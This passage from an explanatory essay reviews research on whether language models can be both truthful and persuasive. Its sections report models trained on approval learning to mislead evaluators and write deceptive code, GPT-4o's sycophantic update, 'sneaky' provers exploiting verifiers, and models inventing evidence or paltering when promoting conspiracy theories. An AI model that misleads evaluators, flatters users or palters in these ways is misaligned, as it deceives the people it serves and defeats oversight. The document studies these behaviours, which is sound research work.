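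### How much of the cost is intrinsic?

The gains in both truthfulness and persuasiveness show that the original prosecutors, like Marks's model with equal weights, could have been better at both. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from training for the wrong target.

The penalised models were still less persuasive than those trained with the outcome-only reward. If the percentages in the table apply to the original shifts of 49 and 37 points, the best penalised models raised the juror's belief by about 64 and 55 points, compared with 86 under the outcome-only reward. On that reading, they kept roughly two-fifths of the persuasiveness gained with the outcome-only reward.

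The researchers thought that the penalised models had not explored enough acceptable ways to persuade, which probably explains some of this gap. The models' own demonstrations brought little lasting benefit, while those written by GPT-5.4-mini raised the larger model's gain from 26% to nearly 49%. Neither set contained misaligned strategies, so the advantage seems to come from imitating a more capable writer. The smaller model gained much less from GPT-5.4-mini's examples.

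Another part of the gap may come from how this courtroom is set up. In some trials the true evidence may be too weak to justify near-certainty, and no honest speech can then compete with an invented confession if the juror believes every exhibit. A more sceptical juror would reward invention less and shrink this part of the gap. The experiment shows that developers can train away much of the misconduct while still improving on the original model, but it cannot show how close an honest prosecutor could come to a dishonest one before a human audience.

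### When people supply the reward

Developers seldom reward chatbots for changing people's beliefs, but many train them on human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one based on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually ran only a few simple tests.

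Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. With the first reward model, evaluators accepted 65% of the wrong answers about the stories, up from 41% before training. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The trained models picked out or invented supporting evidence and wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

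Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), they report that the training program cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story. The model could not learn which answers were right, and the reward could not favour right answers, so training could improve only how plausible the arguments sounded. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

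They then corrected the version of the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

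Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators also work with limited information. The reply has some merit, but it does not explain why the model being trained could not see the relevant part of the story. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or correct the other versions of the experiment. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, a less serious fault.

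The evaluators could read the story and still accepted more wrong answers, so the original finding holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The finding is much weaker evidence that ordinary training on approval has this effect. The story task had an extreme sampling limit, because the model could rarely find the true and well-supported answer. Once the model could find the answer and the reward model could check it, the same kind of reward increased accuracy.

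Fluri and colleagues do not dispute that rewarding approval can encourage misleading answers, and they note that this has already happened in a deployed product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and three days later began to withdraw it. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

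In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. User approval was part of both the reward and the test, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

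The account is a company's early assessment and does not measure factual accuracy or the separate effect of each change. Still, like the courtroom experiment, it suggests that a reward can balance approval with other qualities. That balance depends on the weights, and adding another measure of approval can upset it.

### When correctness is the only reward

Rewarding correctness alone can make a model's answers less convincing, because people may be unable to check them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate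 with solutions from later in the model's training.

To prevent this, the researchers trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

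Over several rounds, the errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler and the verifiers became harder to fool. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more likely to be right. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, at about 60% compared with about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

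They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. This is persuasion training in a setting where every answer is known to be true or false. The prover eventually found ways to exploit the verifier, and the researchers stopped each round when its accuracy fell below 20%. They then retrained the verifier on the prover's solutions, labelled as correct or incorrect, and began another round. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and with some of the larger verifiers it did not collapse during the full 8,000 steps of training.

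The damage from a reward for persuasion therefore depends partly on how well the audience has learned to recognise falsehoods. The juror in the Old Bailey experiment had no chance to learn this. But retraining the verifier requires known answers, which are scarce in politics. In a flawed pilot study, people also became no better at judging the solutions that this version produced.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax arose because the prover had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to make the solution readable.

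Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system with smaller models. They first trained a solver for correctness alone. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single prover trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game was right on 22.3%.

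The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, which suggests that correctness and checkability need not conflict when separate models handle them. A persuader could be split similarly, so that one model establishes the traffic and hospital figures and another turns them into a vivid argument without changing them. However, Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They also note that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its low score.

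## Experiments that require the persuader to tell the truth

In the Old Bailey experiment, the prosecutor could make false claims but faced a penalty for them. Other researchers have tried to prevent false claims by instructing a persuader to make only accurate claims, or by checking its claims before anyone reads them. They then measure how persuasive it still is, which depends mostly on whether the conclusion it argues for is true.

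### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and participants rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that promoted a theory was nearly always arguing for a false conclusion.

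The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The researchers allowed both to invent evidence. In the third, they withdrew that permission from the standard version and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's claims that a web-searching fact-checker scored below 40 out of 100.

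| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change, promoting | Belief change, debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may invent | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Models that were free to lie moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it, but debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 7% moved that far towards one. Instructing the standard model to tell the truth reduced its effect when promoting a theory by about three-fifths. Its effect when debunking fell by about 2 points, which could be chance.

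The model made almost as many checkable claims under the truth instruction as before (12.0 per conversation compared with 12.6, averaged over both sides), so a drop in information density does not explain the loss. It made different claims, and sometimes took the other side. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. Often it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points.

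When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was between 7 and 8 points, or 64% of the standard version's. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall loss largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides. But weaker arguments seem to have mattered about as much. On these figures, the effect would still have fallen by about 4 points, instead of 7, if the model had always argued for the theory.

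The researchers did not preregister the third experiment, and they recruited its participants separately. These participants were 11 years younger on average than those in the first two experiments, but this probably matters little because age did not predict how much people's views changed. A more important limit is that the new prompt both withdrew permission to invent evidence and demanded accuracy, and withdrawing permission might have been enough to produce the result. Participants also knew only that information in the study might be inaccurate, so the model could not benefit from a reputation for truthfulness, as the prosecutor does when the judge knows he must report honestly.

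### Misleading people with accurate claims

The constrained model made few false claims but still moved people towards conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, in which the model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, and put true claims next to each other so that they implied something false. To argue that a city's congestion charge had made traffic worse, a model could similarly cite a real rise in traffic on the ring road and omit a larger fall in the centre.

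Even when the models were allowed to lie, much of their persuasive effect came from paltering. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of promoting conversations raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not far below the averages of 13.6 and 11.9. In the third experiment, the most accurate quarter raised belief by only 5.1 points, so the accuracy of individual claims cannot explain the whole difference. A model that has to be accurate may also add context and hedge its conclusions. The theories on which an unconstrained model stays accurate may also be the ones with the most real evidence.

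*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) compared lying with selecting facts more directly. Language models wrote articles that presented their subject positively or negatively, using exaggerations, fabrications, or facts selected from mainstream news coverage. The lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of the selected facts.

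If that holds generally, a rule against false statements doesn't make slanted news less persuasive, so it doesn't protect readers from the slant. The result for conspiracy theories probably differs because there are fewer helpful facts to use. News coverage of a politician or a company usually contains enough true material for either a favourable or an unfavourable article, but there is much less true material to suggest that the Moon landings were fake.

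The evidence is mixed on whether listeners could tell a misleading model from an informative one. In the first two experiments, people rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's and its information as newer to them. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and dropped the conversations where the model had not followed its instructions, the debunking models received higher overall ratings. These results give little reason to expect users to notice paltering on their own.

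### A model that took the other side

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence and left their developers' safeguards in place. In the table, "Complied" means the model tried to promote the theory when told to.

| Model | Complied | False claims, promoting | Belief change, promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
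| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined in another 15.6%, so someone trying to use it for propaganda would usually have got a rebuttal. This goes further than requiring claims to be true, because the model also rejected the conclusion. GPT-4o promoted theories in 97% of cases, even with OpenAI's standard safeguards in place.

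The three models that complied were about as effective when they debunked the theories, lowering belief by 17 to 25 points. The model that made the fewest false claims raised belief in the theories the most, and the one that made the most false claims raised it the least. Three models that differ in many ways cannot establish a trend, but these results do not support the idea that more lying means more persuasion.

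### Corrections and public posts

Everyone who talked with a promoting model received a correction before leaving. They read that the model might have used false information, then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the persuasion. One participant's confidence that the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the persuasion and fell to 10 after the correction.

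Few people outside an experiment get an immediate correction from someone who has read the whole conversation. The method also suits fabrication better than paltering, where every claim is accurate and the corrector has to supply the missing context rather than rebut a false claim.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly argue against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, public support rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and chance could explain each of these increases. Public support fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory.

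Some of this imbalance comes from GPT-5.2's refusals. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking still changed people's posts about three times as much as promotion did, although the two changed private beliefs about equally. The imbalance was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on whether persuasion means changing what people believe or what they say in public. A campaign that wants people to repeat a falsehood loses less under a truth constraint than one that only wants them to believe it, because lying helps it less.

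### Right and wrong answers in a paid quiz

A quiz makes the truth of the conclusion easier to establish. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some participants took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. "Truthful" persuasion here means arguing for the right answer, even if some of the persuader's claims are false.

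| Persuader | Correct answers, persuader argues for right answer | Correct answers, persuader argues for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude changed more answers than the human persuaders did, both toward the right answer and away from it. It lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when misleading people and raised it by 12.2 points when informing them. The loss was larger because quiz takers were already right about 70% of the time, which left far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right, compared with 26% and 11% for human persuaders.

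Measured this way, the true answer had an advantage of about two to one. Part of this advantage may arise because someone who has guessed wrong is easier to persuade than someone who knows the right answer. In a follow-up with some different questions, DeepSeek v3 persuaded people to correct about 34% of their wrong answers and abandon 23% of their right ones.

When Claude argued for wrong answers, people's compliance also fell over the course of the quiz, by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points in total. It did not clearly fall when Claude argued for right answers. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Nothing similar happened with human persuaders. Liu and colleagues conclude that participants learned to discount the model after seeing that it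 was unreliable.

Claude's advantage over people may come partly from its tone. It used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than people did, and of the five language features measured, only the frequency of such words clearly accounted for some of the advantage. A rule that covers only factual claims would not restrict this kind of certainty.

### When people do the lying

People seem to expect honesty to help them persuade more than it does. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, had 100 students each record one video about a real news event and one about an event they had made up. Students could earn money from either video if a viewer believed it. They expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Viewers, who knew that half the videos were false, believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones.

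A rule to tell the truth would therefore not have hurt these speakers, and might have helped slightly. In another experiment, students could choose whether to record a truthful video or a lie. When a convincing lie paid twice as much as a convincing truth, 67% told the truth. When lying earned the double payment whether or not anyone believed them, only 19% did. The need to be convincing evidently kept many of them honest. But it cannot have been their only reason if they had the same expectations as the first group, because a lie with a 51% chance of double pay would still have earned more on average than the truth.

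Viewers in that experiment had little to judge by except the speaker's manner. In *Truth over falsehood* (2025), Fay, Ransom and colleagues found that truth had a larger advantage in written messages, across four experiments with 4,607 people. Readers found a message more convincing, and were more willing to share it, when its writer, a person or a language model, had aimed for truth rather than falsehood. The false messages often made readers believe the claim less, as Setionago (2026) describes in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*. The model, GPT-3.5, wrote more persuasive messages than people did, especially when instructed to be truthful.

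Across 40,968 ratings, *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* also found that people agreed less with false statements about the climate and thought them less persuasive.

However, we can learn little from these comparisons about how much a truth requirement reduces persuasiveness, because writers who must use false information are severely constrained too. It is better to compare writers who must be truthful with writers who have no restrictions. Fay and colleagues included an unrestricted group, and its persuasive messages were nearly as truthful as those of the group that had to be accurate. When ordinary people argue for an ordinary claim, requiring truthfulness therefore seems to rule out little that they would otherwise have written.

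### Checking claims before sending them

An instruction to be truthful works only as well as the model's own knowledge. In 2024, Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, described a system called PersuaBot that looks claims up instead. It works in four steps:

1. A language model drafts a persuasive reply.
2. The system splits the draft into sections and labels what each is meant to do, such as "tell an impact story".
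3. It checks the claims in each section against a collection of documents. If it finds no support for a claim, it searches for a fact that could do the same job.
4. It rewrites the whole reply around the facts it has found, dropping any section for which it found none.

In one example, the model was asking for donations to Save the Children and invented a story about a girl named Maria whom the charity had helped return to school. Deleting the story would have made the reply accurate but dull. PersuaBot replaced it with a story from the charity's website about Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen.

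The researchers asked 160 people to talk with one of four chatbots about donating. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated PersuaBot's persuasiveness at 3.9 on average and that of its underlying model, GPT-3.5, at 3.5. The documents supported 94% of PersuaBot's claims and 76% of GPT-3.5's. PersuaBot scored higher on both measures, but with 40 people per chatbot, the difference in persuasiveness could be due to chance.

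In simulated conversations on three topics, PersuaBot was only as persuasive as the model it was built on, with an average score of 3.9 with or without the checks for both GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3. An older fact-focused chatbot, which removed unsupported claims without replacing them, scored about 3.6 with GPT-3.5 and 2.9 with Llama 3. Removing claims also sometimes made replies less accurate, because the model filled the gap with something else it had invented. The older chatbot thus lost persuasiveness mostly because it failed to find the right facts, and adding a search eliminated the loss.

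PersuaBot had favourable conditions. There was plenty of true support for its conclusions, such as that the charity deserves a donation, and its documents came from the official websites of organisations with an interest in the outcome. A claim about the charity counted as "supported" if it matched the charity's website. Such a system will be accurate about the sisters but will never mention a failed project that the website omits.

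*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a system consults evidence and still reaches the wrong conclusion. In the system, ED2D, two teams of GPT-4o agents debate whether a news claim is true, using evidence from Wikipedia, and a panel of other agents judges the debate. Users see the verdict and the arguments. ED2D was right on 78% of 448 claims that professional editors at the fact-checking website Snopes had investigated. The researchers then asked 200 people to judge claims with help from ED2D, Snopes, both or neither. The table shows the share of claims they judged correctly.

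| Help | ED2D right, false claims | ED2D right, true claims | ED2D wrong, false claims | ED2D wrong, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

ED2D helped people by about 15 points when it was right, almost as much as the experts did. When it was wrong, it misled them by about 17 points. Since it is right more than three times as often as it is wrong, a user who relied on it alone would still gain about 8 points overall.

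A user who already had the Snopes report would gain almost nothing from ED2D. It added about 3 points when it agreed with Snopes and subtracted about 10 when it disagreed, and these effects cancel out at its actual error rate. The figures are rough because each condition had only 25 people, but they show that looking up evidence does not make a persuader safe when its conclusion is wrong.

### Uneven accuracy between two sides

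The same instruction can also leave one side of an argument less accurate than the other. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election, and for candidates in Canada and Poland in 2025. Claims for Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than claims for Harris on a scale from 0 to 100. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai pointed out that the inaccuracies were uneven even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful.

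Twelve other models showed the same imbalance when Lin and colleagues had them write opening replies to 400 of the participants. The imbalance was much smaller elsewhere. Claims for the conservative candidate scored about 1 to 3 points lower in Canada, depending on the model, and about 6 points lower in Poland. In conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the two sides were about equally accurate.

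A model did the fact-checking, so its political bias could have produced the American result. To test this, the researchers showed 80 of the statements and their ratings to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every rating. However, the ratings reflect the selection of facts as well as the truth of claims. One paragraph about Trump's economic record scored 25 partly because it relied on "a biased selection of facts", while a paragraph against a proposed tax on unrealised gains scored 95 even though the checker made a similar complaint about it. Some of the measured inaccuracy is therefore paltering, which the checker penalised inconsistently.

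The side arguing for Trump was less accurate than the side arguing for Harris, but no more persuasive. The share of people intending to vote for the model's candidate rose by 1.4 percentage points for Trump and 2.1 for Harris. In Canada, the researchers also told some models to avoid facts and evidence. This lowered accuracy by about 5 points and cut the gain in intended votes for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. It had no clear effect on the gain for his opponent, Mark Carney.

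A truthful speaker is also less persuasive when the audience suspects bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to persuade 2,144 Americans of economists' consensus views while remaining truthful. Some participants first read a warning that its training data favoured the opposing party. ChatGPT was less persuasive with these participants, although its instructions were the same for everyone.

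### The cost for true, false and contested conclusions

Sampling can remove only part of what a truth constraint costs. Let M again be all the messages a speaker could send and T the accurate ones. With a limited number of draws, the measured cost is the difference between the most persuasive message found and the most persuasive accurate message found. If the model gives every message some probability and the selector scores them correctly, then as the number of draws grows, this difference approaches

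highest R(m) in M − highest R(m) in T.

In the long run, drawing more samples cannot bring the loss in persuasiveness from requiring truthfulness below this level. Extra samples can even increase the measured loss at first, because they turn up more persuasive lies as well as more persuasive truths.

When the conclusion is true, a persuader that has to tell the truth is usually almost as persuasive as one that can lie. Truth-constrained GPT-4o debunked conspiracy theories about as well as it had when it was free to lie, and PersuaBot was just as persuasive once it could look up facts to replace the claims it had made up. The difference is larger when a true conclusion is hard to demonstrate, because the ideal evidence doesn't exist or nobody has found it, or when an accurate speaker has to hedge the conclusion.

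When the conclusion is false, the most convincing evidence for it often has to be invented. If no engineer ever confessed to faking the Moon landings, a model cannot truthfully report such a confession, however many replies it generates. It is unclear how much of GPT-4o's loss of persuasiveness came from this limit, because the researchers always sent the model's first reply instead of searching for a more persuasive one. A search could probably have recovered some of the loss by finding more misleading combinations of true facts. That would make the trade-off seem smaller for the persuader but leave the listener worse off.

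A stricter constraint, which Evans and colleagues call broad truthfulness, also forbids misleading people with true statements. When the evidence clearly rules out a conclusion, a message that gives listeners an accurate picture of that evidence cannot also convince them of the conclusion. The constraint then removes the whole persuasive effect, by definition, and sampling cannot restore any of it. GPT-4o came close to this in the conversations where it began by setting out the facts and ended by arguing against the theory.

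When the conclusion is a contested policy, the truth constraint applies only to the supporting claims, and both sides usually have many true ones to choose from. None of these experiments randomly imposed the constraint on policy arguments and measured how much persuasiveness was lost. Indirect evidence suggests the loss is small. Allen and colleagues found that selected facts worked as well as fabrications, and in the 77,000-person study, telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive.

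Requiring the truth can still make a particular argument much less persuasive. Suppose the case for a city charge rests on a 30% fall in hospital admissions, but the real fall is 3%. Drawing more samples from the model can't make the 30% figure true. It can only help the model find a different argument, perhaps about journey times or bus fares, and whether that argument is less persuasive depends on whether residents care as much about transport as about their children's health.

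## Can a model produce, and can anyone pick out, the true and persuasive output?

A campaigner who wants an argument that is both true and persuasive can fail to get one in two ways. The model may not write one in any of its n answers (a failure of production), or it may write one that nobody identifies as both true and persuasive (a failure of recognition). More samples help with production, but they do little for recognition and can make it harder.

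### Selecting for both qualities at once

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and a perfect truth check passes a tenth of them. If truth and persuasiveness are independent, the 100 answers that pass are a random sample in terms of persuasiveness. With normally distributed persuasiveness scores, the highest of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.51. The truth check therefore lowers the top score by an average of 0.73 standard deviations. The campaigner can make up the difference by generating 10,000 answers, since about 1,000 of them would pass.

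That loss is small by the standards of the 77,000-person study. Choosing the best of 12 replies, which is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, increased the Llama models' effect on opinion by 2.3 points. At that rate, a loss of 0.73 standard deviations would be about one point, and less for developer-trained models, whose replies vary less.

A correlation between truth and persuasiveness considerably changes how much persuasiveness is lost by choosing a true answer. This loss is the gap between the most persuasive answer in the batch and the most persuasive true one. The batch still has 1,000 answers, 100 of them true. In the table, true and false answers vary equally in persuasiveness, but their averages differ.

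| Average persuasiveness of true answers, compared with false ones | Correlation of truth and persuasiveness | Cost of the truth check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | −0.29 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 lower | −0.15 | 1.2 |
| The same | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 higher | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 1 higher | 0.29 | 0.1 |

A correlation of only −0.15 raises the loss in persuasiveness by two-thirds, and one of 0.15 halves it. When the averages are equal or favour truth, the loss shrinks slowly towards zero as the number of draws grows. Going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 lowers the middle figure only from 0.73 to 0.61. When true answers average half a standard deviation lower, the loss never falls below 0.5, and that 0.5 behaves like an intrinsic conflict. If false answers also vary more than true ones, as the invented answers did in an earlier example, the loss grows with every extra draw.

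Which row applies depends on the audience. Experiments with people mostly found that false claims persuade no better than true ones, which suggests the middle row or below. The simulated Old Bailey juror favored invented claims, which suggests the rows above the middle one.

### A whole conversation, a reply or a single claim

The pass rate for a long conversation may be far below one in ten. If each of k claims is true with probability q, independently of the others, all of them are true with probability qᵏ. The average conversation in the 77,000-person study had 5.6 claims, and 84% of claims were accurate, so about 38% of such conversations would be wholly accurate. Conversations with the most persuasive settings averaged 22.5 claims, and 70% of claims were accurate, so only about one in 3,000 would have no false claim.

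That figure is based on discarding the whole conversation if it contains a single false claim, which makes the sampling limit look hopeless. A developer could instead check each reply or claim and resample only those that fail. The next table shows the average work needed to produce one wholly accurate conversation of 22.5 claims across seven replies.

| Unit checked and redrawn | Chance that one draw passes | Draws needed | Claims written in total |
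|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.03% | 3,057 conversations | 69,000 |
| Reply | 32% | 22 replies | 71 |
| Claim | 70% | 32 claims | 32 |

The model and its error rate are the same in every row, but the first method requires about 2,000 times as much writing as the last. Checking replies also allows some selection for persuasiveness. Of 12 candidate replies, about four would be wholly accurate, so the most persuasive reply is chosen from about four instead of 12, which lowers persuasiveness by 0.6 standard deviations per turn.

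Independence is a strong assumption, and it probably understates the share of conversations that are wholly accurate. Suppose half of the conversations are on topics the model knows well, where 90% of its claims are true, and half are on topics where only 50% are. The average is still 70%, but the share of wholly accurate conversations rises to about one in 21, nearly all of them on the familiar topics.

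For single claims, the assumption errs the other way. The figure of 32 draws is correct only if every redraw has a fresh 70% chance of being true. A model that always gets the same seven facts in ten right and the other three wrong will never fix those three by redrawing. It has to look them up, as PersuaBot did, or use different facts, and the argument may then lose the point that the false claim supported. Checking and redrawing claim by claim therefore works only if the model sometimes gets right a claim it first got wrong.

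### Facts that a model holds but does not state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often that happens with short factual questions. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters). They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is correct. They did not train it on the test questions, so its successes suggest that the model itself holds the information.

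| How the answer was chosen | Correct, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Model's default answer | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 | 22.0% |
| Probe's favourite of 1,000 | 23.7% |
| Probe's favourite, with the correct answer added if it was missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect selector | 44.3% |

For 56% of the questions, the model produced no correct answer among its 1,000 attempts, so even a perfect selector would have failed. For another 21%, it produced at least one correct answer, but the probe selected a wrong one. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which no check based on the model's own knowledge could pick out.

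Surprisingly, adding the missing correct answers to the pool raised the probe's success rate by 8 points (fourth row). In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. In one example, they asked Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked both forms of the Volvo answer first.

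Larger models hold many more facts but still often fail to recall them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63% of those from the least visited. This is a problem for persuasion about local policy, where the best evidence may be a figure that few people have looked up.

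The same models could often pick out correct answers that they could not produce. A model might correctly name the club where Oasis played its first concert, yet fail to name the band that played its first concert there. When Calderon and colleagues offered several answers to choose from, these reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones.

The definition of recall is strict, however. A model had to be right in more than half of its gradable answers to each of four versions of a question, so a fact that counted as not recalled could still appear in some samples. The results show that a single answer often misses what the model has stored, but not that searching through many answers would miss it too.

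Letting a model reason before it answers can help it reach a correct answer more than drawing extra answers does. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, drawing up to 100 answers to each question both ways. With reasoning, more questions got at least one correct answer, in some cases nearly twice as many. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the rest came from recalling related facts, which led the model to the answer.

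Models sometimes also invented facts on the way to an answer, and the final answer was then more likely to be wrong. Checking units smaller than the finished answer helped here too, since favouring attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct improved accuracy in a simulated selection test.

### Truths that training has made rare

A model may also leave out a fact because its developer trained it to. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. They wrote 90 test questions, listed more than 1,500 facts that complete answers could include, and pooled ten answers to each question. They counted a fact as found if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted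 it.

One small Qwen3 model gave 26% of the facts at first, and 73% after further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. The training could not have taught it those facts, so the model must already have had them. Ordinary chat data also helped, though less, which suggests that part of the effect came from weakening the earlier censorship. No method removed false answers completely. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the results are weaker evidence about subjects on which a model never answers truthfully.

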